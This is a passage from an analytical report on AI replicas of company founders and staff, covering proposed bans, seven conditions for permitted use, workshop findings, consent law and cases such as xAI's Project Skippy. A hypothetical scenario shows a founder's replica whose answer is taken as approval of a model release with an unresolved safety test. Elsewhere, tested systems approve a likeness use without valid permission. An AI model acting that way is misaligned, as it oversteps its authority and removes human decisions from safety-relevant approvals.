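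The argument is strong for earnings calls because there are only four a year and the real person can attend. It is much weaker for Meta's staff, few of whom could talk to Zuckerberg anyway. The staff receive much of the benefit as well as the risk, so the arrangement is less one-sided than on an investor call.

### Who wants a ban

No one clearly argues for a full ban, one that would cover even a labelled replica made with the depicted person's consent. Dennett comes nearest, but he objected to counterfeits "who can pass for real". The historian Yuval Noah Harari also wanted technology executives to face 20 years in prison for letting bots pass as humans, according to Fortune (2023). Yet in a 2024 New York Times essay, reproduced in Picciano's *What Happens When the Bots (and AI) Compete for Your Love?* (2024), he welcomed AI systems into many conversations as long as they identify themselves.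 In a passage from his book *Nexus* on Goodreads, he also proposes outlawing deepfakes of specific real people. That ban would cover Alexandr Wang's video of Sam Altman more clearly than a labelled replica that Altman had commissioned.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposes a law that, applied strictly, would let an official replica use its founder's face but forbid most of its conversation. In *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, he asks the US Congress to ban deepfakes of living people's voices and images without their express consent, except for obvious parody. That rule would allow Zuckerberg's replica, since he has evidently consented to it. But Marcus also wants chatbots to stop using the first person, which would prevent a replica from really speaking as its founder.

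Inderes wants chief executives to keep avatars off earnings calls, and appeals to them to stop without calling for a law. Other partial bans are easy to imagine, though they don't seem to have prominent advocates:

- A ban on public use would end Reid AI and Richard Liu's shopping broadcasts, but Allaire could keep his double for Circle's staff.
- A ban on use with staff would do the reverse. It would protect the people whose pay depends on the person depicted.
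- A ban on photorealistic faces would stop the Zuckerberg replica as Meta planned it and allow Nvidia's toy-like Jensen Huang. It would also have allowed Sandström's phone line, which had no face.

Many critics stop short of any ban. Leo XIV refused to authorise an artificial pope that would have given people "a personal audience" through a website, and said the pope was high on the list of people who should not be represented by an avatar, according to Catholic News Service's *Pope nixes 'virtual pope' idea, explains concerns about AI* (2025). In his 2026 message, however, he asks for regulation and clear marking of AI content, and says the task is to guide digital innovation, not to stop it. Carpenter warns that executive clones may suggest a lack of accountability at the top. Carr, in *Will AI Zuckerberg help employees feel more connected?*, doubts that an avatar can make staff feel that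 someone is listening, especially while Meta is cutting jobs. She cites a LinkedIn straw poll in which 68% of respondents said an AI version of their chief executive would make them feel less connected, and 3% said more connected. The respondents were self-selected and mostly guessing about something they had never tried, so the poll is evidence of hostility to the idea but of little else.

### What a ban would cost

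A full ban would give up the access that defenders of replicas value and restrict otherwise lawful speech. Harari's answer to the speech objection is that freedom of speech belongs to humans, not bots. That argument works against a network of bots that nobody takes responsibility for, but not against Reid Hoffman, a human who wants to present his own views through Reid AI. Outsiders could also object, since a satirist may want to build a mock founder that answers questions. Legislators who draft likeness laws face the same objection.

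The objection is much weaker if the ban isn't a law. A board can tell its chief executive not to use a replica, and a founder can decline to have one, as the pope did, without the state silencing anybody. But if the founder controls the board, a voluntary ban lasts only as long as he wants it to.

### How the evidence could settle it

Opponents of labelled replicas have to predict that people who know they are talking to a replica will still believe it more than an ordinary chatbot that gives the same answer, even when the answer is wrong. If a clear label removes that extra trust, a labelling rule would achieve most of what Dennett wanted.

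Critics should also expect employees to attribute statements to the founder that only the replica made. A company could check this by comparing the replica's chat records with what staff believe the founder told them. Critics should expect trust in the founder and open disagreement with him to decline over time, whereas defenders predict that both will increase. If the critics are right, founders will also hold fewer live question sessions once they have replicas. If founders hold just as many, the replica has made them more available, and the complaint about absent leaders is much weaker.

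The most direct test of the conflict of interest would be to put the same awkward questions, about a safety failure or a round of layoffs, to the founder, to his company's replica of him, and to a replica that outsiders had built from his public statements. Opponents should expect the company's replica to give the answers most flattering to the company. If it were as frank as the others, they could still object on principle to a product that speaks for its maker, but they would find it harder to show that it had misled anyone.

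## The case for permitting it under conditions

People who would permit replicas under conditions think the harm comes from a few features that a company can remove: the depicted person didn't agree, the audience didn't know it was a replica, the replica's answer counted as a decision, or nobody could get past it to a human. They build on cases like Klarna's synthetic double of David Sandström, which would have been much harder to object to if staff could have pressed a key to reach him in person, even with the same voice and the same apology. A replica without those features would still make a founder's thinking available to far more people than he could ever meet.

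Some evidence suggests that people think about these features separately. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) made distinct judgements about how much work an AI agent should do, how closely humans should stay involved, and who should keep authority over important decisions. The study suggests letting people delegate the work while marking points where the agent must stop for approval. But it concerned AI agents in general, and staff may find it harder to separate advice from authority when the agent simulates their boss.

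Writers on different kinds of replica have arrived at similar rules, though their agreement isn't evidence that the rules work. Tech Policy Press' *digital twins demand a new social contract* starts from John Danaher and Sven Nyholm's principle, which requires consent, some benefit, openness with the people who deal with the replica, steps to limit harm, and a setting where the real person isn't needed. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025), which is about replicas of the dead, proposes permission given in life, strict disclosure, very little power for the system to act, and a right for the family to pause or retire it. It also proposes consent from the people who talk to the replica, which would be awkward for an employer to arrange. Hurshman and colleagues base their case-by-case judgements on harm and proportionality, supported by values such as transparency and authenticity.

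### Seven conditions

Adapted to a developer's replica of a founder or employee, the proposals come to about seven rules:

1. The depicted person agrees in writing to particular uses, audiences and subjects.
2. A label stays on screen, or recurs in speech, for the whole conversation.
3. The replica has no power to approve anything or make promises.
4. Anyone who talks to it can ask for a human instead.
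5. The company keeps a log of its answers, and the depicted person reviews it.
6. Permission runs out on a set date unless the person renews it.
7. The replica never appears in at least one channel, so people know that a message there comes from the person.

Requiring specific written consent stops a company from simulating developers who never agreed to it, or from using a simulation in ways they didn't agree to. An engineer who agrees to the use of her voice in a product demonstration hasn't agreed to its use in answering customer complaints for the next ten years. Her consent means less if she couldn't safely have refused, and even freely given consent is useless if nobody later checks that the company is keeping to its terms.

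*Consent as Continuing Governance* (Ren, 2026) tested whether AI systems could check for consent before a person's likeness was used. Five systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, received requests from a fictional marketing team to use one researcher's face, with the researcher's agreement to the experiment, in a conference programme or a skincare advertisement. Each request came with a record showing that the researcher had given permission, refused it, withdrawn it or limited it to the other purpose, or that no permission was on file. When the prompt stated that every use needed valid permission for that purpose, the systems approved all 60 permitted requests in the main English tests and none of the 540 requests without valid permission. When the prompt omitted the rule and asked for a brief and caption for the advertisement, they went ahead without permission in 12 of 75 cases.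 Software can therefore enforce the limits of a person's consent if it is explicitly given the rule.

The label is meant to prevent impersonation, but it can get lost in copying, and how much it changes what people believe is a separate question. Ren also found that a notice of this kind, which protects the audience, can weaken the protection of the person depicted. With no permission on file, the systems approved none of 29 requests. When Ren added a note that the picture was AI-generated, they approved 5 of 30, and 8 of 30 when the note also named the marketing team as the image's copyright holder. This was a small pilot with a single face, so it shows only that the problem can occur. The systems approved none of the 30 requests that came with both a note about the picture's origin and an explicit refusal, which suggests that companies should record refusals as carefully as permissions.

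The rule against approvals and promises is meant to prevent decisions that no human made. At least one firm already sells replicas on these terms. IT Business Net's *ESW Publishes Guidance on Executive AI Digital Twins* (2026), a press release from the consultancy ESW, describes a "twin" that explains what an executive's criteria and past decisions suggest but leaves any real decision to a person. The release shows that a vendor expects customers to want the rule, but it contains no results. The rule also does not limit the replica's informal influence.

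The right to speak to a human would have fixed the main fault in Sandström's phone line, but it can't be a right to speak to the founder. If even one in a hundred of Meta's employees asked for ten minutes each month, Mark Zuckerberg would spend about 130 hours a month on them. The company has to name deputies who can settle things, and employees have to feel that asking for a deputy won't look like a complaint about the boss.

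The log is meant to catch statements the depicted person wouldn't endorse. *I Can't Join, But I Will Send My Agent* (2025), which proposes AI stand-ins for people who miss meetings, attributes such statements to imperfect training data, biases in the language model, and prompts from the other participants. ESW has the executive mark each answer in a summary as right, partly right or wrong, and says a few minutes per cycle is enough. But if one answer in a hundred is wrong and a founder reads 20 picked at random, he has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one error. For a 95% chance, he would have to read about 300. The log also lets him read what employees told his double, so those who hoped to complain safely may say less.

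An end date keeps a replica from outlasting the person's views or job. The start-up Sensay plans to make AI versions of departing employees that stay on as a kind of consultant, according to The Straits Times. Without an end date, an employee's replica could still be advising her former colleagues years after she joined a competitor. But renewal easily becomes a formality, which weakens this safeguard.

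Barring the replica from the channel where the company decides on releases protects the founder's real messages there from suspicion. If everyone knows that the replica never posts in that channel, they can trust that a message under the founder's name is his. A single exception would undermine that trust, and the company will be tempted to make one when he is ill or on a plane.

### What managers and workers imagined

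Hu and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon and Emory universities, asked managers and workers what they would want from an AI copy of a manager. They presented the results at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. The researchers held six two-hour workshops, each with three to five people, and put managers and workers in the same room. Participants recalled occasions when a manager's presence or absence had mattered and imagined the same events with an AI copy in the manager's place. They then spent 15 minutes writing a short story about one such future, and the others responded in character as managers or workers. The researchers rotated the speaking order and encouraged workers to challenge the managers. This method, called design fiction, is supposed to bring out worries that people might not voice in an ordinary interview.

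The participants imagined four jobs for the clones: standing in for a manager, passing information upwards, doing routine work and spreading a manager's guidance more widely. In their examples, one marketing manager sent an avatar with prepared talking points to an important meeting that clashed with a family emergency, and another manager had a clone sound out small groups before a general assembly. Routine work included approving invoices and leave. A third manager proposed approving bands of decisions in advance. Her team could then ask the clone whether a choice was acceptable to her, and would alert her when they needed her authority. A worker in another session warned that constant guidance could make people dependent on it.

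Managers feared coming back to find themselves responsible for things the clone had said, and a worker who revised her work on its advice expected to be "the one who takes the fall" if the advice was bad. Workers also feared losing the casual contact with a boss that helps people get promoted. Several would conclude that their work was unimportant if a manager sent a clone to a one-to-one meeting. Participants thought people would trust a clone at first because they trusted the manager, but would gradually lose that trust if they couldn't tell which of the two had written a message. They also expected faster work, fewer managers and a weaker sense of belonging across the organisation.

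Their main proposal was to increase a clone's autonomy gradually. They distinguished three aspects of autonomy: how closely the clone resembles the manager, how much it says without being asked, and what it may do. These can vary independently, so a plain text bot that keeps interrupting may seem more intrusive than a lifelike clone that only relays approved messages. Some participants found a cartoon or a glowing orb less deceptive than a realistic face. One manager wanted each clone to display its permission level, so that nobody would act on its orders until it had reached "Gold".

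Participants also wanted a protected right to "human-only" interactions, but they disagreed about where it mattered. A company vice president thought a clone could take over all induction of new staff, because he found it repetitive. A worker early in her career thought that was when she would need a real person. Others wanted a human to review any decision to hire, fire or promote, and one suggested that a union or other third party could organise appeals. Hu and colleagues recommend letting workers bar the clone from settings such as evaluation without seeking a manager's approval each time. They also recommend holding managers responsible for decisions made in their name.

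Imagined scenarios from 23 people can show what problems rules need to address. For example, the disagreement over induction is a good reason not to let managers alone decide which meetings are reserved for humans. The workshops can't show how common any of these views is, how people would behave with a real clone, or whether the proposed rules would help. They also can't rule out worries that nobody raised. If one worker in ten had a particular fear, a random sample of ten workers would still miss it about a third of the time. This sample wasn't random, since the researchers recruited through professional networks, mailing lists and social media. They also acknowledge that participants had trouble imagining real alternatives to the existing hierarchy while managers and workers sat together.

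All but one of the participants belonged to teams of 35 people or fewer, where workers could expect to see their manager. Their sense of insult at meeting a clone may therefore not extend to companies where most staff have never met the founder. The participant closest to AI development managed software testing for the infrastructure behind large AI models. He wanted tight limits on what a clone may disclose, because a remark that cash was short could cause panic. An AI developer would have the same problem with a remark about a failed safety test.

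### May the release go ahead?

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer is preparing a new model for release on Friday, and one of the tests for misuse had a borderline result. The founder normally makes the final decision, but he is travelling, so she asks his AI replica in the company chat whether the release may go ahead.

Without the conditions, the replica searches the founder's old messages for passages that resemble the engineer's question. It finds several about earlier releases, most of them impatient because he tends to write about releases when they are late, but nothing about that morning's test result, which she mentioned only in passing. It replies in his style that this looks fine and the team should ship now and fix the rest next week. The engineer knows she is talking to a replica, but she pastes the answer into the release channel under the founder's name. The release manager,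 who has been waiting to hear from him, takes it as approval. The model goes out on Friday without the founder's approval, and he learns about the test on Monday.

Under these conditions, the founder's written consent covers product strategy and past decisions but not release approvals. The replica, labeled as a replica, answers that it can't approve a release. It quotes the questions he asked before the previous release, including whether anyone outside the team had repeated the misuse tests, and offers to send her question and the test result to him and his named deputy. The release software accepts approval only from those two people's accounts, and the replica can't post in the release channel. The deputy reads the result, has the team run the test again, and approves the release on Monday, three days late. When the founder reviews the log, he corrects a quoted question that he no longer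 thinks is sufficient.

Most of the protection in this example comes from the release software. The label gave the engineer no new information, though it would have helped the release manager if it had not been lost when the text was pasted. Instructing the replica not to approve releases would provide weaker protection, because language models sometimes fail to follow instructions. The engineer could also ask what the founder would *probably* think. If the replica answers that he let a similar result through in March, she may stop worrying and play down the test in her request to the deputy. The replica would then have influenced the release without anyone breaking a rule.

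The founder could use decision bands, like the manager in the workshops. He might say in advance that a release can go ahead without him if every safety test passes and the team hasn't changed how it trains the model. The replica could then tell the engineer whether her case meets those conditions, but she could also find out from a one-page checklist.

### Objections from both sides

Supporters of unrestricted use can object that a replica meeting those conditions may be just a search tool with the founder's face, since it decides nothing, keeps announcing that it is a machine and refers hard questions to a human. ESW's twin lacks even the face because it copies only how an executive reasons.

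How much the conditions reduce a replica's usefulness depends on how it is used. Circle's staff, who try out ideas on Jeremy Allaire's double, don't need it to approve anything or to be mistaken for him, so they would lose very little. The conditions would rule out a twin that makes decisions for its owner, like the one Eric Yuan wants. The objection is therefore sound for replicas that act on someone's behalf, but much weaker for replicas that people only consult.

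Opponents of replicas have a harder objection, which is that a company cannot remove the harm and keep the benefit. One manager in the workshops thought people would be more open with a clone of someone they knew than with a generic agent. That openness is much of what a company gains from using a likeness, but it also makes a wrong or self-serving answer more dangerous. None of the seven conditions removes this danger while keeping the openness, although a narrow written consent could bar the replica from the subjects on which the company has most reason to want a flattering answer.

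Opponents also doubt that the conditions would last. At Wasabi, a storage company that doesn't develop AI, an employee first made an avatar of the head of sales as a joke. According to the Straits Times article, the practice caught on, and the chief marketing officer has since used a video of his avatar to present at a board meeting he couldn't attend. Allaire's double likewise grew from a drafting aid into an adviser for the whole company. As far as the article shows, neither company had rules like these, but both cases suggest that a use spreads readily once people like the results. A developer would feel extra pressure to relax its rules because it may want to sell the product, and a simulated Zuckerberg that keeps referring people to someone else would be a poor advertisement for it.

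Some of the conditions would probably fail sooner than others. A founder can stop reading the log without anyone noticing, and the right to reach a human is of little use if the deputies take a week to answer. Giving the replica an account in the release software, by contrast, is a deliberate act that leaves a record. A company that means to keep its conditions should therefore enforce as many of them as it can through software and access rights. Tech Policy Press argues that ethical conditions also need enforceable legal rights behind them. Those rights matter most at a developer whose founder controls the board, since he could order engineers to change the software.

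Staff might themselves defend the conditions, but workshop participants expected employers to replace workers who refused to deal with a clone. One worker thought that people with scarce skills could refuse. At an AI developer, that would protect leading researchers far better than support staff, who are also less likely to have another way to reach the founder.

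## Whether founders and staff can give valid consent

Nearly everyone who would permit replicas under conditions wants the depicted person's written agreement. But a company can easily get a signature from someone whose salary it pays, so a signature alone is weak evidence of valid consent. Whether the consent is valid depends on what the person knew, whether she could have refused, how much she agreed to, and whether she can still change her mind.

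The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explains each of these requirements in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020).

Consent is informed if the person knows who will use her data, which data they will use and for what purpose, and that she may withdraw her consent. To consent to a replica of herself, she would also need to know who can talk to it and whether it will use her name. Consent is specific if she can accept one purpose and decline another. The Board considers purposes such as "marketing purposes" or "future research" too vague without more detail. It wants to prevent *function creep*, the gradual expansion of data use to purposes that nobody mentioned at the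 start.

A founder or employee gives consent freely if they can refuse, or withdraw later, without suffering for it. Withdrawing must also be as easy as agreeing. The European Data Protection Board gives the example of a music festival whose ticket buyers can accept marketing with one click but have to phone a call centre in working hours to cancel it. That breaks the rule, even though the call is free of charge. If there is a dispute, the company has to prove that the consent was valid.

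### The founder's consent

A founder who controls his company passes most of these tests easily. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, has helped test his own replica, and risks nothing by refusing to have one. He can also order its deletion if he dislikes it.

Sam Altman gave unusually broad consent when OpenAI launched Sora, its app for generating videos, in September 2025. Users could record themselves and choose who could put them into generated clips: only themselves, people they approved, mutual followers or everyone. Altman chose everyone. Clips of him soon filled the app, including one that showed him stealing computer chips from a shop. The clips weren't replicas, but they are a good test of consent. Altman understood the technology, and nobody could punish him for declining. The app also let him revoke his permission and delete videos of himself, though it couldn't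 recall copies that people had already posted elsewhere.

Altman's permission covered only Sora. It did not allow Alexandr Wang of Meta to put Altman in a furry suit in an advertisement for a competing product a year later.

A founder can consent only for himself, but the material for his replica includes other people's words. Jeremy Allaire trained his double partly on Circle's internal communications. Fine-tuning on a founder's correspondence also uses the messages he received. An employee who told the founder about an illness or a quarrel with her manager never agreed to let that message be used to train a system her colleagues can question. A company can reduce the problem by using only the founder's speeches and memos, but it would lose the private exchanges that show how he responds to people.

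A founder's control can also end abruptly. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days. If the company had been running an official replica of him, the directors who had just removed him would have controlled it in the meantime, and staff might have asked it whether they should resign. Agreements with founders should therefore state who may switch the replica off and what happens to it if the founder leaves, even if that seems unlikely.

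### An engineer's consent

A junior engineer at an AI developer may know as much about the technology as the founders do, and more than the lawyers who drafted the consent form. She is better informed than most workers but no freer to refuse. Her manager will notice if she declines, and she may need the job to pay her rent or keep her visa. Bloor Research offers every new employee a digital double as standard. It may mean this as a benefit, but a recruit in her first week would have difficulty finding out whether she can decline.

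How freely a person can refuse depends on how much they would lose by saying no, and rank is an imperfect guide to that. A leading researcher with offers from three rival laboratories can refuse almost anything, while a vice president near retirement with unvested shares may feel unable to.

### Project Skippy

The best-documented case of an AI developer asking its staff for recordings of their faces comes from Elon Musk's company xAI. In April 2025, xAI asked more than 200 employees to join an internal effort called Project Skippy, according to documents and messages that Business Insider described that July. The employees were AI tutors, who train the chatbot Grok by rating and correcting its answers. The company wanted them to film 15- to 30-minute conversations with one another so that a model could learn how faces move when people talk and react.

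The engineer in charge assured the tutors that their faces would never appear in a product, and the consent form stated that the purpose was not to create a digital version of them. Some tutors were still uneasy, and some declined to take part. One asked whether the company could make a person's face say something they had never said.

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal published a fuller account, which other outlets relayed. At an April meeting, xAI lawyer Lily Lim had told tutors that the company was developing avatars for Grok's users to talk to and needed employees' biometric data to make them seem human. MediaPost's *Musk Reportedly Used Employees' Biometric Data To Train xAI Companion* quotes the licence that employees signed as "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, sub-licensable, royalty-free". This let xAI use the data indefinitely and pass the rights to other companies, while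 the tutors would earn nothing from later use. Only the "non-exclusive" term favoured the tutors, because it left them free to license their faces elsewhere.

Several tutors asked at the meeting whether they could withdraw their consent. The project leader told them to raise any concerns with the contacts on the second slide. Gizmodo's *xAI Employees Were Reportedly Compelled to Give Biometric Data* reports that nobody there told them whether they could opt out. A week later they received a note stating that tutors would take part in recording audio or video, and that "such data is a job requirement to advance xAI's mission".

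In July xAI released Ani, an anime-style companion whose instructions called for her to undress and be sexually explicit. Some employees who had contributed recordings were put off by how sexualised she was. An xAI spokesperson replied "Legacy Media Lies" when Gizmodo asked for comment.

The accounts differ on how free the tutors were to refuse. Business Insider found people who had opted out, while the Journal wrote that employees felt compelled. Both can be true if xAI tolerated some refusals but then called participation a job requirement. Either way, a tutor who read that note would reasonably have feared losing her job if she refused.

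The project did badly on the other tests as well. The tutors knew avatars were coming, but their reaction to Ani suggests they hadn't expected one like her. The engineer's assurance was much narrower than the licence, and a company that later wanted to do more would rely on the licence. Those who asked about withdrawal didn't get an answer. These findings are fairly solid because they come from the form, the note and a transcript of the meeting, but it is less clear how many tutors objected to Ani.

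### Training on a face and speaking as its owner

Project Skippy didn't produce a replica of any employee. A model trained on many faces learns how a mouth forms a vowel or how eyebrows rise in surprise, and can apply those movements to a cartoon. Nobody who talks to Ani thinks a particular tutor is speaking. A tutor may feel degraded by having helped make Ani, which is a real harm, but Ani can't misrepresent the tutor's opinions to the tutor's colleagues.

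If a replica of a named employee, such as a safety engineer, tells a product team that a test was good enough, her colleagues may hold her to it. She therefore has to agree to the replica's audience and subjects, and needs some way to correct its answers. If her recordings are used for general training instead, it may be enough to tell her which products will use the data and let her keep her recordings out of ones she objects to.

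The same video can be used as training data or to make a replica, and the licence quoted in the press would probably have covered both. A company that wants only training data can limit the licence to that use, and ask again if it later wants a replica.

Developers have since found other ways to learn from their staff. In August 2026 Musk told employees of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, that Grok would train on the "sum total" of the company's information and inherit their "thoughts and ideas and beliefs". He called the employees the AI's parents. Hong (2026) notes in *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* that SpaceX had not publicly explained which employee data it would include. A Grok trained this way would still speak as Grok, but an archive of everyone's work contains most of what the company would need to make a text replica of any employee.

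xAI at least offered money when it wanted employees' tax returns to improve Grok's grasp of tax. It promised them $420 each in early 2026, but had still not paid two months later, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Fails to Pay Staff $420 for Giving Their Tax Returns* (2026). Payment doesn't invalidate consent, and the European guidelines allow incentives. An employee who sold her tax return for $420 and never got the money has good reason to want it back, though, and it is hard to return once a model has trained on it.

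Meta made a much bigger attempt in April 2026, when it launched the Model Capability Initiative, which recorded employees' mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screenshots to teach AI agents how people use computers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Meta pauses mandatory AI training program that tracked employee keystrokes*, the programme was reportedly mandatory for most staff and also gathered conversations, transcripts and performance-related information. Meta told staff it would use the data only to train the agents. More than 1,500 employees signed a petition against the programme.

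*Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that Meta made a concession by letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. Without an exemption, an employee would have had to pause it 16 times to avoid being recorded for an eight-hour day, assuming Meta allowed consecutive pauses.

On 22 June Meta halted the collection because sensitive data from the programme had been open to everyone at the company, as The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) reports. The programme was still on hold in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). A petition by some 1,600 people had won only a pause button. If Meta's staff have so little say over the collection of their keystrokes,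 an individual employee can hardly expect much say over a replica.

### The Californian and New York statutes

California, New York and Illinois have similar laws about contracts that let a company replace a person's work with a digital copy of that person. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2602* (2024) added a section to the state's Labor Code. New York's law began as Senate Bill 7676B and is now titled *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (New York State Senate, 2025). The California and New York laws apply to new performances from 1 January 2025.

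Under either law, a clause that permits a replica fails only if it lets the replica do work the person would otherwise have done in person, it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended use, and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company signs a contract that lets her employer copy her voice and face "for any business purpose". The company builds a replica that answers colleagues' questions about the search code she maintains.

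| Element | What the laws require | The engineer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The replica does work she would otherwise have done in person | Met for questions she used to answer herself |
| Vague description | The clause gives no reasonably specific account of the use, and the use doesn't fit her contract and the original recording | Probably met by "any business purpose" |
| No representation | No lawyer negotiated the replica rights for her in clear signed terms, and no union agreement expressly covers replicas | Met, unless she hired a lawyer or belongs to such a union |
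| Realistic copy | California: a highly realistic, readily identifiable voice or visual likeness. New York: a voice or likeness that a layperson couldn't readily tell from the real one | Met by a good voice clone, but probably not by text |

She could therefore argue that the clause doesn't bind her. The rest of her contract would survive, because both laws strike out only the part about the replica. Neither law requires the company to delete the replica or pay her, so she would have to seek those remedies under other law, such as the law of voice and likeness.

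The company could easily fix the clause by writing "to answer colleagues' questions about the search code, in voice and video, on the internal chat system". That would probably describe the use well enough for the clause to stand, even though she had no lawyer. Lopez, Kelley and Mantrala, in *New York’s Digital Replica Law and its Impact on Artificial Intelligence*, stress that a contract with only two of the defects remains valid. These laws therefore make employers explain what they want, but if the explanation is clear, they don't protect an employee who would lose her job by refusing. They also don't give her a right to withdraw. The proposed federal NO FAKES Act would at least limit how long such licences last.

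Neither law is limited to entertainers. Both refer to "personal or professional services", which is broad enough to cover an engineer, and New York's text mentions an employment contract, so an ordinary employee has a decent argument from the wording. But both laws grew out of performers' fears of being replaced, and they use the vocabulary of film and music. A court would have to decide whether an answer about a software bug counts as a "performance". Lopez and colleagues, who are employment lawyers, discuss New York's law as an entertainment measure and suggest that the state might later regulate AI in other industries.

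Replicas that only write are probably outside both statutes. California's requires a voice or a visual likeness. New York's doesn't put "visual" before "likeness", so a lawyer might argue that it covers writing style, but its comparison with a person's "authentic voice or likeness" fits sounds and images much better. A system trained on the engineer's messages could answer under her name without triggering either law. Text replicas are also the cheapest to make, and companies already hold the messages needed to train them.

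The replacement requirement leaves out some realistic replicas too. Zuckerberg would never have talked to each of Meta's employees himself, so a replica that did so wouldn't clearly be taking over work he "would otherwise have performed". This hardly matters for him, but it matters more for an engineer whose replica keeps answering questions after she has left, since the company can argue that she would no longer have been there to answer them.

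### Employee consent in Europe

GDPR applies more widely because it covers any information about an identifiable person, including the messages used to build a text replica. It also makes it harder for employers to rely on agreements with their staff. The European Data Protection Board thinks employees are unlikely to be able to refuse their employer without fearing the consequences, so employers shouldn't rely on consent for most of the data they handle about staff. In its view, employees can consent freely only in exceptional circumstances, when refusing will have "no adverse consequences at all".

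The Board describes one case in which staff could give valid consent. A film crew is coming to an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there whether they mind appearing in the background. Anyone who minds gets an equivalent desk elsewhere until the filming ends. A company that wants to make replicas of its staff could do something similar by inviting volunteers, not telling managers who refused, and giving those who refuse the same work and prospects. This is feasible for a demonstration video, but harder if a replica makes the employee it simulates more productive, because those who refuse will then look slow by comparison even if nobody means to punish them.

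Greece's privacy regulator took a similar position when it fined PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, over its handling of employee data. Birketts' *Greek Data Protection Authority fines PwC over unlawful processing of employee data* reports the fine and adds that British guidance follows the European approach but doesn't forbid employers from using consent.

An employer that can't rely on consent needs another legal ground. In its 2017 opinion on data processing at work, the Article 29 Working Party, the Board's predecessor, discussed three:

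- **Contract.** An employer may use data that it needs to carry out the employment contract, such as bank details for paying wages. It can pay an engineer without copying her voice, so this ground would rarely cover a replica.
- **Legal obligation.** Tax law, for instance, requires employers to process salary data. It is hard to think of a law that requires a replica.
- **Legitimate interest.** An employer may have a good business reason for using the data. The method must then be necessary, proportionate and as unintrusive as possible, and the reason must not override the employee's rights.

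Legitimate interest is the only promising legal basis. A company has a good reason to keep an engineer's knowledge available to her team. But a searchable archive of her technical notes could do that without speaking as her, so it is hard to call a talking copy necessary. The argument for using her face is even weaker, since her face adds nothing to an explanation of the search code.

Regulators distrust employee consent because they want to protect employees, yet an employer that relies on legitimate interest doesn't have to ask them at all. An employee who has given valid consent can end the arrangement by withdrawing it, but if her employer relies on legitimate interest, she can only object, and the company may continue if it has compelling grounds. The best arrangement would be for the company to pass the necessity test and also let staff refuse. It would have to be honest about which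 ground it was using, because the Board considers it unfair to tell people that their consent counts when the company is relying on something else.

The European Commission has proposed changing GDPR so that companies could expressly rely on legitimate interest for AI training, unless people's interests override it. Noerr's *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, wanted to delete that article and leave only a weaker passage in the preamble. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) reports that the proposal was still before the Council and the European Parliament in July 2026. If it passes, a company could more easily defend training a general model on staff emails, but it would still have to justify making a system that speaks as one of the people who wrote them.

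### Changing one's mind and leaving

Under GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make the earlier use of an employee's data unlawful, but the company must stop using the data and must delete them unless it has another lawful reason to keep them. It can't quietly switch to legitimate interest as its legal basis after she withdraws consent. According to JD Supra, the Greek regulator treats a withdrawal as an absolute ban on further processing.

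A company can delete an employee's messages from a retrieval archive much more easily than from a fine-tuned model. If it promises staff a right to withdraw, it should therefore build most of their replicas with retrieval and written instructions.

Consent becomes harder to rely on when an employee leaves, because the employer then has the most use for a copy and the employee has the least control over it. A former algorithm engineer at Baidu, a Chinese company that develops AI models, said that colleagues had used his work history to build an agent that could handle much of his workload. Digital Watch's *AI-powered employee replicas challenge existing labour norms* reports that they could keep asking it technical questions and assigning it tasks after he left. It isn't clear that the agent spoke in his name. If it didn't, it was closer to an interactive manual than to a replica, though he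 might still resent it.

A gaming company in Shandong, which isn't an AI developer, did something similar with a former human-resources specialist. It trained a system on old chat logs and work documents to answer routine questions, draft invitations and make spreadsheets. City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (2026) reports that she had agreed and found it "kind of fun". But The Jerusalem Post, which drew on a different Chinese newspaper and refers to the specialist as a man, says the report of consent came from a current employee. A second-hand account from someone the company still employs is weak evidence that the specialist agreed freely.

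Chinese legal scholars have criticized such systems. One expert told China Daily that a person's ways of thinking and communicating are part of their privacy, and that a company may not train AI on an employee's data without the employee's knowledge. Wang Yegang, a law professor in Beijing, argued that a replica that uses someone's real name, voice and identity to communicate with others violates their personality rights, which are the legal rights to control the use of one's name, face and voice. These are opinions, not court rulings, but under them a replica that speaks as a departed colleague would face more legal risk than an anonymous agent with the same knowledge.

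Some workers have chosen sabotage over negotiation. An engineer at the Shanghai AI Laboratory made colleague.skill, a satirical project about turning one's colleagues into software, which spread quickly. Within a week someone had released "anti-distillation.skill", a tool for "washing" the knowledge in documents before an employer could use them, according to Caixin Global's *When employees leave their AI clones carry on working* (2026). Employers therefore have a selfish reason to respect refusals, because people who can't refuse openly may feed the system rubbish.

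After an employee leaves, the company could ask again for her consent to be simulated. She no longer fears for her job, so her answer is better evidence of consent than the one she gave when she was hired. If she agrees, the company can pay her as it would pay a consultant. Her severance pay and reference shouldn't depend on her answer, or she would be under pressure again.

### After death

Tang Xiao'ou, a founder of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, died in December 2023. A few months later, a synthetic version of him made by the company gave a speech at its annual event. Staff knew that he was dead, so it couldn't have deceived them about who was speaking, and many may have taken it as a tribute. But Tang couldn't check the words or object to them. Caixin Global reports that after the death of Zhang Xuefeng, a college-admissions adviser, outsiders started a project called "Zhang Xuefeng.skill"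 to distil his expertise into an AI system.

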